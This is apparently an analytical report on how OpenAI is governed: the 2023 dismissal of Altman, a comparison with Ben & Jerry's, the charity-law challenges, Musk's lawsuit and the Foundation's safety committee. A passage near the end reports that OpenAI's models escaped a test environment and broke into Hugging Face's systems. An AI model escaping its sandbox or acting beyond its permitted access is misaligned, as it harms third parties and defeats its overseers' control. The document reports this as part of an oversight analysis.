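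Informal power can also grow over time. Weiss points out that venture investors pay in stages, so their leverage increases as a startup's cash runs down. OpenAI's directors faced investors, a cloud provider and a star founder at once, all of whom wanted the same thing.

Weiss also worries that guardians will understand the technology less well than the founder does, but OpenAI's directors made more ordinary mistakes. They misjudged how employees would react, had not confirmed important claims with the people involved, and relied for much of their case on two executives who both changed sides within three days. Someone who knew little about AI but had removed a few chief executives might have done better. The board could have verified the memo, secured a successor the staff would accept, and prepared an explanation it could publish. It might still have lost, because it would still have had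 no computers of its own and the employees would still have cared about the price of their shares.

### Ben & Jerry's and the guardians who did too much

Weiss and the *Harvard Law Review* chapter mostly expect guardians to do too little. Fried and Reiter accept that this can happen, but argue that guardians may also do too much. Because investors cannot replace guardians, and no pay scheme can reward them for serving a goal as vague as the good of humanity, guardians may harm both the investors and their own mission, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They know of only three companies where self-appointed guardians could override outside investors for the sake of a mission sharply at odds with profit: OpenAI, Anthropic and an ice cream maker.

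Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978, and the company became known for its progressive politics. By 1999 its shares had lost nearly half their peak value, and in 2000 the consumer goods company Unilever bought the whole company. To get the deal, Unilever agreed to a board of 11 directors on which it filled two seats. The other nine directors elected one another, and only a majority of the nine could have one of them removed. These nine had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and for the "essential integrity" of its brand, and could block any use of the trademark that they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finance and operations and appointed the chief executive.

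For two decades the two sides handled their disputes privately, although the directors sometimes considered suing. The board says its objections in 2008 persuaded Unilever to keep a Vermont factory open.

A dispute over Israel ended this truce. Avi Zinger, a businessman, had held the license to make and sell Ben & Jerry's there since the late 1980s, and also sold it in the territories that Israel captured in 1967. In July 2020, the board resolved to end sales in Israeli settlements in those territories. On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's license when it expired at the end of 2022, but would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, had added the line about staying against the board's wishes, and the directors complained about it to NBC the same day. Fried and Reiter doubt that the company could have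 left the territories without also leaving Israel, because Israeli law prohibits sellers from refusing customers on the basis of location.

Most of the backlash fell on Unilever. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, including a New York fund with $111 million of its shares. Zinger sued, as did consumers in Israel and investors in the United States. Unilever very quickly lost almost $10 billion of its market value, far more than Ben & Jerry's was worth. It is unclear how much of this loss the backlash caused, because Unilever published disappointing results at around the same time and one news report blamed rising commodity prices. The chief executive announced his retirement the following year, but he had also faced a failed acquisition and the arrival of an activist investor.

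In June 2022 Unilever bypassed the directors, who had wanted the ice cream withdrawn, and settled Zinger's lawsuit by transferring to him the rights needed to run the business in Israel and the territories, including the Hebrew and Arabic versions of the brand name. Zinger had been a licensee whose contract was running out, but he could now sell the ice cream indefinitely.

Ben & Jerry's independent directors sued Unilever, which settled in December 2022, promising $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and agreeing to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers. A second lawsuit followed in 2024 over whether Unilever had kept those promises. Unilever then moved its ice cream brands into a separate company, Magnum, which split off in December 2025. Magnum imposed a nine-year term limit on the independent directors, which disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The rest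 resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge these changes.

### Does the comparison hold?

Fried and Reiter find the same two problems at OpenAI. First, the dismissal nearly wiped out the investors. Second, Altman stayed while most of the directors left, and some of the researchers reported to care most about safety left later. Fried and Reiter count Sutskever and Murati among these researchers, and both founded competitors.

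The dismissal put investors at risk, but they avoided a loss, as the $80 billion valuation three months later shows. The harm to the mission depends on what the directors were trying to achieve. If they wanted to slow down risky products, the dismissal clearly backfired. If they wanted a chief executive whose word they could trust, they failed, but the effect on safety is harder to judge because it depends on whether the new directors oversee Altman any better than they did. Fried and Reiter reply that the dismissal caused double trouble, for investors and for the mission, whatever the motives were. That is true of the danger to investors, but nobody can say the directors achieved the opposite of their aim without knowing what it was. The departures are also ambiguous evidence, since Sutskever and Murati both signed the letter asking for Altman's return and might have left anyway.

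Ben & Jerry's directors had limited powers and used them to take a position on an international conflict, whereas OpenAI's directors had full control and replaced a chief executive, which is an ordinary task for any board. Fried and Reiter argue that the Ben & Jerry's position fell outside the company's historical mission, which was supposed to be nonpartisan, although the directors claimed that it fell within their responsibilities. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that the stakes differ. Losing $10 billion over an ice cream license is absurd, but a loss of that size could be worthwhile if it prevented a serious AI accident.

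The sample is also small. It covers two companies, and guardians whom investors cannot remove failed in both. The record looks better when counted by year, because Ben & Jerry's had about twenty years without an open conflict, and researchers rarely study quiet years. Fried and Reiter do not claim that such guardians will always fail. Fried also discloses having been an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.

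The comparison may be strongest where it supports Weiss. In both cases the guardians used a formal right, but somebody else controlled what they needed to make it effective. Unilever could hand the Israeli business to Zinger, and Microsoft could hire OpenAI's staff. Both missions suffered because the guardians acted and then lost. If they had won, investors might still have been angry, but Ben & Jerry's would have left the territories and OpenAI would have had a new chief executive.

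Suppose the board of Tern, the hypothetical company from earlier, distrusts its founder. If the founder stays, the mission loses 10 points. A successful dismissal does no harm, but after a failed one the founder returns with a friendlier board, and the mission loses 15. If the chance of success is one half, dismissal loses 7.5 points on average and is worth trying. If the chance is one in five, it loses 12, and the board would do better to wait. The break-even chance is one in three. Directors can infer very little about whether their chance is higher than that from their legal right to dismiss the founder.

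Fried and Reiter expect future companies to let a large majority of shareholders remove the guardians, as Anthropic does. This would limit the risk to investors and make guardians more reluctant to start conflicts, including ones the public would want them to win. It would not have improved the chances of OpenAI's directors. Having their own staff to check what managers told them might have helped, as might a second supplier of computing power.

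## Who can hold a charity that owns an AI company to its purpose?

When Altman returned in November 2023, OpenAI's charity kept all its legal powers and soon had mostly new directors. In December 2024 those directors announced a plan to give up the charity's control of the company. Neither investors nor the public could vote them out. Two state attorneys general, a public campaign and one very rich donor tried to hold them to the charity's purpose.

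### Who can go to court

A charity holds its assets for a stated purpose, and its directors may not use them for a different one, however worthy. The state attorney general normally enforces this rule because the beneficiaries are the public as a whole. OpenAI's charity answers to the attorneys general of both Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters and assets. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

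Suppose a charity controlled the hypothetical company Tern, and the charity's directors skipped the six months of tests to please investors. A neighbor who feared an accident could not sue them, because the neighbor has no special stake in the charity. An engineer who resigned in protest would probably fail for the same reason, as would a competitor, who might only want to slow Tern down. Lawyers call the right to bring a case "standing", and courts limit it here because a charity that anybody could sue would spend its money defending itself.

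Donors' right to sue is less clear-cut. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who presided over Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, traced the history in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. Until 1964 only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year the state's Supreme Court also allowed trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charity to sue, partly because it saw practical problems in relying on one official. The second edition of the *Restatement of Trusts*, a summary of American trust law that many courts follow, excluded donors, but the third lets them sue, and Gonzalez Rogers followed the third.

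That helps only some donors, because a gift to a charity's general funds, probably the most common kind, creates no trust that the donor can enforce. Musk claimed that he gave his roughly $38 million on the conditions that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and make its technology open source. OpenAI's lawyers replied that the money came without conditions, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers left the question of whether the gift had conditions for the trial.

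Former employees were in an even weaker position. A group of them who thought charity control was essential asked to file a brief supporting Musk's case. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) then quoted their praise for the 2019 structure in the company's defense.

### Did OpenAI need to end the charity's control?

Under the December 2024 plan, OpenAI's for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation (PBC) and run the business without the charity. The charity would receive shares and hire its own staff for projects in health care, education and science.

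OpenAI's reasons for restructuring were mostly financial. In its letter to Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, OpenAI said that GPT-3, released in 2020, had needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, released two years earlier. Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI in 2025 and Google $75 billion, whereas donors had given OpenAI's charity $130.5 million in total. OpenAI could offer investors only capped profit interests, not ordinary shares. Many declined, and those who invested made their money conditional on a prompt restructuring. Some could withdraw it with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. OpenAI also argued that if it fell behind, AGI would end up with companies that had no charitable mission.

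This is fairly good evidence that OpenAI needed ordinary shares, although it comes from the party that wanted them. It is poor evidence that the charity had to give up control, because an investor can hold an uncapped share of the profits in a company whose directors a charity appoints. OpenAI eventually chose this arrangement. In May 2026 CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* put the company's value at $852 billion, so charity control had evidently not deterred investors.

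Money may not have been the only motive. In February 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Altman shared restructuring plans with Microsoft. According to the record that Gonzalez Rogers reviewed, one aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". US tax law does not allow a charity to serve private interests in any substantial way. OpenAI had itself agreed to the investors' conditions that it later cited as a reason to restructure. Critics asked the attorneys general to find out whether the board had formally approved a funding round on those terms, and what it knew at the time.

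### The argument from purpose

Those critics were the signatories of the Not For Private Gain letter of April 17, 2025. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, ten people who had worked at OpenAI, and Hart and Zingales, the economists behind the theory of amoral drift. Their legal argument starts from the purpose stated in the charity's articles, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is one way to pursue that purpose. Another is in OpenAI's charter, which commits it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI and start helping it.

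The next step relies on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case which held that the people who control a charitable foundation have a special duty to advance its goals and protect its assets. An action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals exceeds the charity's legal powers, even if directors with no conflict of interest approve it. The signatories argued that giving up control was such a threat, because control over a leading AI developer was worth more to the charity's purpose than any sum of money. They compared the plan to a charity for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good works.

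No court has ruled on this argument. Its weakest part is probably the value it puts on control, which achieved very little when the directors tried to use it in November 2023. Someone could reasonably think that billions of dollars for outside safety research would do more good than a right to appoint directors who cannot stand up to the staff and Microsoft. The signatories partly anticipated this objection by also asking for a board that has its own staff and budget and regularly receives information about possible conflicts with the mission.

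They had a better answer to OpenAI's point about competitors. If OpenAI must win because its rivals have no duty to humanity, the public has a reason to prefer OpenAI only while it has that duty. The plan would have removed the duty, which was the main thing that set the company apart.

### The reviews and the reversal

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on October 9, 2024, after news of the restructuring came out. Her office hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis. In California, a deputy attorney general wrote to OpenAI on December 6. CalMatters (2025) reported that the deputy cited clauses under which OpenAI's assets were "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose" and asked how OpenAI planned to transfer those assets.

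On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control after all. Jennings's office says the two attorneys general prompted the change, and OpenAI said it had consulted both of them and civic leaders. The public letter had appeared only 18 days earlier, so its influence is hard to separate from that of months of private talks.

The investors' conditions probably gave the attorneys general leverage. OpenAI needed to restructure soon to keep its funding, and a lawsuit from either state could have delayed the restructuring for years, even if the state eventually lost.

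Some critics thought the new plan solved less than it seemed to. A second letter from the campaign, Not For Private Gain (2025), pointed out that an attorney general supervises the charity, not the company. Under the old structure, the charity managed the company directly, and a written agreement put the mission ahead of profit. Under the new one, it would appoint the directors of a PBC, who by default must balance the mission against shareholders' returns. The charity could dismiss directors who chose profit, but their replacements would have the same legal duty. *OpenAI Must Remain Accountable to the Public and its Charitable Purpose* (Dorff and Whitmer, 2025) warned that the attorneys general might end up commanding "a body that lacks the power to execute their judgment".

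In July 2025, CalMatters (2025) carried a different proposal from a coalition of critics, who wanted OpenAI to transfer all its charitable assets unrelated to governance, at a fair valuation, to a new and fully independent charity. The coalition also wanted California to examine whether OpenAI had complied with charity law.

Neither state took that route. In late October 2025, both agreed not to object to the recapitalization in return for commitments on charity control, safety decisions and advance notice of major changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said the attorneys general could not "sanitize" OpenAI's conduct through a "hastily arranged deal". The complaint about haste is hard to accept because Delaware had spent more than a year on its review, although California signed only two weeks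 after OpenAI's last formal notice.

### How well does an attorney general do this job?

The two attorneys general got OpenAI to abandon its original plan without filing a lawsuit, which nobody else had managed. OpenAI had a strong reason to make concessions because it needed their consent for a quick and secure transaction. A company has much less reason to make concessions in an ordinary year, when it is releasing products and does not need the state's consent.

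Even a transaction may not attract regulators' attention. In 2019 OpenAI's charity moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed to the new for-profit company. OpenAI says that the charity received a stake of fair value in return, based on an independent valuation, and that it reported the change to California. Delaware opened its review more than five years later, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous.

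Expertise is another problem. An attorney general can hire bankers to value a stake, but judging whether a model is safe to release takes people who understand the technology, and Frazier has argued that these offices lack the resources for such work. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) helps a little by allowing the office to hire experts at the charity's expense to review major transactions such as a change of control, but not the release of a new model. California also stated that it was "expressly and solely relying" on information and assurances from OpenAI, though it reserved all its rights and could still act if the information turned out to be false.

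Both attorneys general are elected, and both their states gain from having OpenAI there. California's agreement opens with statements about thousands of jobs, tax revenue and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to the state's economy. Its first commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, as far as its mission and its directors' duties allow. Delaware earns a lot of money from incorporating companies, and in *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons welcomed the deal partly because it reinforced the state's position in corporate governance. The Daily Journal's *Bonta approves OpenAI restructuring, saying he got concessions* (2025) mentions a heavy lobbying campaign before California's approval.

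None of this proves that local interests decided the outcome, and the two offices did win a concession that OpenAI had not wanted to make. But a headquarters in San Francisco does not help most of the people the charity is meant to benefit. If safety required OpenAI to shrink, California's attorney general would have to enforce the mission even though doing so would hurt the state's workers and reduce its tax revenue.

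### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk's lawsuit was the one serious attempt to enforce the charity's purpose without an attorney general. He sued in federal court in August 2024 and later that year asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to block the restructuring. She refused in March 2025 but offered a fast trial because of the public interest at stake. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust existed.

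Musk dropped his fraud claims before the trial began in the spring of 2026. Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained, Fortune (2026) reported. Musk alleged breach of charitable trust, meaning that they had used his gifts for something other than the agreed purpose, and unjust enrichment, meaning that they had wrongly kept benefits gained at his expense. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. He wanted Altman removed and sought a sum that press reports give as $134 billion or $150 billion, thousands of times what he had donated.

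Musk's evidence included private notes that Brockman wrote in November 2017, soon after he and Altman had assured Musk of their commitment to the nonprofit. In one note, Brockman wrote that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI's lawyers answered that Musk had favored a for-profit structure too, as long as he controlled it. Musk had also proposed in writing that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow".

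OpenAI called two law professors, Daniel Hemel of New York University and John Coates of Harvard, who testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company. Coates said it had generated around $200 billion in value for the charity. That is a strong rebuttal to the accusation that somebody had looted the charity, but it does little to show whether the company still served the charity's purpose, which was the complaint in the Not For Private Gain letter. Schizer, testifying for Musk, had concentrated on how a nonprofit board should supervise its chief executive, so the experts were partly answering different questions.

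On May 18, 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding at once and said that substantial evidence supported it. According to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese law firm's account of the case, the first question on the verdict form was whether each claim was out of time, and jurors had to skip the remaining questions if it was. They therefore never decided whether Musk's gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it.

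The deadlines for Musk's various claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Altman had sent Musk a term sheet for the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". He argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he understood the full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public.

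The jury's finding is easy to understand on those facts, but it shows a problem for any donor who watches a charity change slowly. If Musk had sued in 2019, he would have been challenging a company that a charity controlled, with capped returns and hardly any revenue. By the time the stakes were obvious, it was too late to sue.

Musk promised an appeal, but by mid-August 2026 he had not been able to start one. A party can normally appeal only when a whole case is over, and this case still had a second phase, in which Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition. On May 19 he asked for a separate final judgment on the charity claims. According to Mondaq, Gonzalez Rogers had not entered one when its account was written, and Musk had filed no notice of appeal. (The appeal that xAI filed that summer belongs to a different case, about trade secrets.)

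Gonzalez Rogers has appointed another federal judge to mediate the competition claims and all other claims without a final judgment, MLex (2026) reported. These appear to include the charity claims, so Musk and OpenAI could settle those in private, with nobody representing the public.

Musk was poorly placed to defend the charity's purpose because he owned a competitor. In April 2026 OpenAI asked both attorneys general to investigate what it called his "improper and anti-competitive behavior", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026). Standing rules exist partly to stop rivals from using a charity's purpose as grounds to attack it in court. But few donors without a grudge would have paid for such a case, and it made Brockman's notes and the 2022 restructuring plans public.

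### Requests to California and the SEC

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labor and philanthropic groups, soon asked Bonta to revisit the October agreement, and a statement from the Economic Security Project cited the evidence the lawsuit had uncovered. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that the coalition also asked him to look into OpenAI's contract with the chipmaker Cerebras and OpenAI executives' ties to that company.

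Two of its members, Bracy and Orson Aguilar, then announced in a commentary, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), that Bonta's office had confirmed an "ongoing investigation" into OpenAI in reply to a public records request. The investigation may not be new, since California had used the same phrase for its review in December 2024. It is separate from the subpoena that New York's attorney general served on OpenAI in June 2026 for a coalition of 42 states. That subpoena demands records on advertising and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026).

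OpenAI had filed its first papers for a stock market listing. The coalition also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI fully disclosed the risks of its structure. Bracy and Aguilar argued that many buyers would be surprised to learn that a charity, legally bound to put its mission above the share price, chose the company's board. They added that the charity could sell its entire 26% stake and still choose the board, through a special share called Class N stock. The SEC was meanwhile proposing to require less disclosure from the companies with the most valuable new listings.

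The SEC's job is to protect investors, so it cannot make OpenAI's charity follow its purpose, but fuller disclosure could help indirectly. If the prospectus warned shareholders that the mission might cost them money, they would find it harder to claim later that the company had misled them, and directors could refuse a profitable release with less fear of a lawsuit. The warning might also lower the share price, and with it the value of the charity's stake.

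## What does the OpenAI Foundation control since 2025?

The October 2025 agreement with California, which EyesOnOpenAI wants Bonta to revisit, is only six pages long. In it, OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, made commitments about how it would control the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Delaware obtained almost the same commitments in a separate statement. Neither side can end the California agreement without the other's written consent, and the Superior Court in San Francisco settles disputes. Several of the most important clauses depend on documents that OpenAI has not published.

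### Choosing the directors

Only the Foundation can appoint the company's directors, because it alone holds the Class N stock that carries this power. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the power lasts as long as the Foundation keeps the stock, and the Foundation's board alone decides whether to give it up. The power does not depend on the Foundation's percentage of ordinary shares, which is probably shrinking. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain (2026) calculates that the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to 22.3% if investors received new shares for all of that money.

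The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- amend its corporate governance guidelines;
- change its stated public benefit, which is the same as the Foundation's mission;
- sell itself or a material part of its assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other shares that can vote on the election of directors, with some exceptions for a class called Class B;
- change its charter or bylaws in a way that hurts the Class N holder more than others.

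The Foundation can use these approval rights to block the obvious ways around its appointment power, such as issuing Class N stock to a friendly investor. But it can use them only to refuse proposals, not to set the company's budget, choose its products or decide how fast it trains new models.

The Foundation must give California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material cut in the Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The notice counts only if it includes all the material facts. It does not give the attorney general a veto, so an attorney general who objected would still have to persuade OpenAI or go to court.

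The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains the difference by citing the company's charter, which also lets shareholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months, which would be three of the nine directors the company had in September 2026. The Foundation would choose the replacements.

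Such a vote would be hard to win. When the recapitalization closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the shares, and employees and other investors held 47%. If every share carries one vote, a motion the Foundation opposed would need nine-tenths of the other shares and could not pass without Microsoft. With the Foundation's stake at the lower 22.3%, the motion would need about 86% of the others. Investors' power to punish directors for caution is therefore weak, but it grows as the Foundation's stake shrinks.

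### Where the mission comes first

If OpenAI's directors faced Tern's choice between releasing a model now and testing it for six months, they could not use the shareholders' loss from waiting to justify releasing it, as the directors of a typical PBC could. On safety and security issues, the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests or any other interest.

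The Foundation is a shareholder, with a stake worth roughly $190 billion. A halt that cut the company's value by 1% would cost the Foundation about $1.9 billion. By comparison, in March 2026 it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. The wording also seems to rule out counting the loss in value as harm to the mission, though a director might be tempted to do so because the money would have gone to good causes.

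The usual balancing rule for a PBC applies to everything else. Not For Private Gain criticizes the stricter rule for not explicitly covering lobbying, for example. OpenAI could handle every release carefully and still lobby against a law that required other companies to do the same, and its directors could consider profit when deciding whether to lobby.

OpenAI has not publicly defined the limits of safety and security. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, told the Associated Press that the committee's concerns go well beyond threats to human existence and include, for instance, a chatbot so badly designed that it damages people's mental health (Fortune, 2025). The memorandum applies the mission-only rule to everything the committee's members do in that role, so the committee can probably bring a new subject under the rule by taking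 it up.

Not For Private Gain compared the final structure with the old one and with OpenAI's original plan. The table gives its main findings.

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission ahead of profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Charity's control | Managed the company | None beyond a minority shareholder's rights | Appoints directors, can remove them, and can block releases on safety grounds |
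| Attorneys general's oversight | Yes, through the charity | No | Yes, over the charity's powers and the new commitments |
| Majority of independent directors | Yes | Not required | Required |
| Charity governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI, and help it | Yes | Not by default | Yes, in OpenAI's charter of principles |
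| Charity's stake | About 2%, plus profits above the caps | Roughly 9% to 19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold |

The campaign called the outcome a substantial improvement on the 2024 plan but a significant downgrade from the old structure. The loss of authority over AGI is probably the largest part of the downgrade. Previously, the nonprofit was to govern AGI, and its board was to decide when OpenAI had reached it. That decision would effectively have ended the partnership with Microsoft. Now an independent panel of experts must verify any declaration that OpenAI has reached AGI, and Microsoft keeps some commercial rights through 2032 even after AGI arrives, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

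The promise to help a safety-conscious competitor is weaker than it looks in the table. The company must publish the charter that contains this promise and use the charter's principles to carry out its mission. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

### When a model passes but the committee objects

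The Foundation controls what the company releases mainly through the Safety and Security Committee. The committee is part of the Foundation's board, and its chair cannot be a director of the company. It can require safety measures, up to and including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

For example, OpenAI might build a chatbot that is no better than its predecessors at hacking or designing weapons, but that encourages the delusions of some vulnerable users in long conversations. The company's Preparedness Framework, its main policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, sets thresholds for biological and chemical, cyber and AI research capabilities, and the chatbot would stay below all of them.

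Under that framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and Altman, or someone designated in his place, decides whether the model is safe enough to release. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) uses this procedure to distinguish having the legal right to intervene from using it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to satisfy Californian and European law, leaves most details of release decisions to the older document. The company sends the committee important updates to the newer policy "for oversight".

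If the committee orders a halt, its authority comes from the memorandum, and its members may consider only the mission. By September 2026, OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework to mention the committee's power to stop a release. The company's duty to obey comes mainly from a contract with the Foundation that was supposed to give the committee an "effective approval right" over actions relating to safety and security. The memorandum entitles California to a copy of the contract, but OpenAI has not published it, so outsiders cannot check which actions it covers or what happens if the company goes ahead despite the committee's order.

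If Altman released the chatbot despite the order, the Foundation could presumably sue the company for breach of contract. It could also replace the company's directors. The Foundation's full board would probably have to take either step, and most of its members also run the company.

It is less clear whether the Foundation's board could overrule its own committee. The answer should be in a written resolution that the board passed on September 15, 2024, but it is also unpublished. OpenAI's public descriptions from before the restructuring differ. In September 2024 the journalist Jay Peters quoted the company as saying that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board". Five months later, OpenAI (2025) told governments preparing for the Paris AI summit that the committee itself could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The memorandum fits the second description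 better, but it promises to preserve existing practice without describing it. The Foundation must tell California in advance about any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum does not specify the committee's members other than its chair.

Investors would have trouble challenging the halt. Under the charter, the company's directors must ignore investors' financial interests on this subject, so a lawsuit for failing to balance those interests would probably fail. Investors could try the two-thirds vote, but it can remove directors only from the company's board. Kolter is not on that board, and committee members who are would keep their seats at the Foundation.

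If someone overruled the committee, California could sue over the memorandum, and either state could claim that the Foundation's directors had breached their duty to the mission. Members of the public could do neither. The states would find it much harder to act if the committee had never objected, because they would have to find out that it had considered the problem and then show that it had let the model through for commercial reasons. The memorandum provides for meetings with some of the Foundation's directors every six months and with senior company staff every quarter, but the company can release a model between meetings. The structure therefore protects a halt from investors fairly well, but offers much less protection if the committee stays quiet or the Foundation's board wants it to.

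### Nine people on both boards

In September 2026, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sat on the company's board. As Foundation directors, these nine are supposed to supervise the company's decisions for the public, but they also help make those decisions as company directors, who have to weigh profit on most questions.

OpenAI's *Our structure* defends the overlap between the two boards as a way to "avoid fragmented governance" and make the mission and the business advance together. This defense has some force, because the directors who dismissed Altman in 2023 complained that managers kept them poorly informed, and someone who sits on both boards routinely sees the company's papers. But well-informed directors may still be unwilling to say no. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors in this position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the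 potential for profits."

Several directors also have outside business with OpenAI. Not For Private Gain found that six of the ten directors serving before the latest appointment had commercial ties to the company or its market. Adam D'Angelo, whom OpenAI named to the Safety and Security Committee in 2024, runs Quora, which owns the chatbot service Poe, a major OpenAI customer. David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, run the financial companies Nubank and BNY, which are also customers. Most of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who qualifies. Directors on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

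The overlap also affects who can dismiss the chief executive. Bylaws adopted during the restructuring require the votes of two-thirds of the company's non-employee directors, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026), which relied on court papers from Schizer, Musk's expert witness. Under the old structure, a simple majority of the charity's board was enough. Altman is the only employee among the nine company directors, so dismissing him would take six of the other eight. The 2023 board would have met this requirement, since all three of its outside directors voted to dismiss him. The Foundation could replace company directors who refused, but it is unlikely to do that because most of them also sit on its own board.

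Lack of money should not stop the Foundation from hiring independent staff. The company must provide whatever people, models and research access the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if they disagree about the amount. Even so, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of any employee dedicated to overseeing the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, to work on grants and general operations, and had no chief executive that September. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization," even though the Foundation has the power to stop a release.

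### What the committee has done with its power

The best available evidence is Kolter's testimony at the same trial, in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back. He did not name the models in the testimony that Not For Private Gain quotes, and OpenAI does not appear to have published any of the committee's decisions. The lack of pushback could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has never asked it to give up much.

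A worse problem arose before any release. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on June 27 but advised that stopping it was unnecessary. The incident fell within the committee's remit, which covers the development of models as well as their release, and OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. It is not publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about earlier escapes.

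Because of this and other incidents, Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that directors may consider only the mission when deciding safety issues. The incidents give the attorneys general fair reason to ask questions, but they are weak evidence of a breach, because employees can misjudge a danger without any director having weighed profit against it.

Weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that such a model can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had delayed parts of its development to strengthen the safeguards, and judged on September 1 that they were good enough for release. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model two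 days later, mentions the committee, so it is unclear from them whether the committee requested the delay, approved the release or did neither. In 2024, OpenAI had announced that the committee and the board had reviewed the safety assessment of an earlier model, o1.

On September 9, Paul Christiano announced that he was joining the Foundation's board and the committee. Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests. The OpenAI Foundation said he attends the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer. Both attorneys general had required a second director who serves only on the Foundation's board by late October, and he appears to be that director. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will stay out of OpenAI matters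 and all evaluations of AI models.

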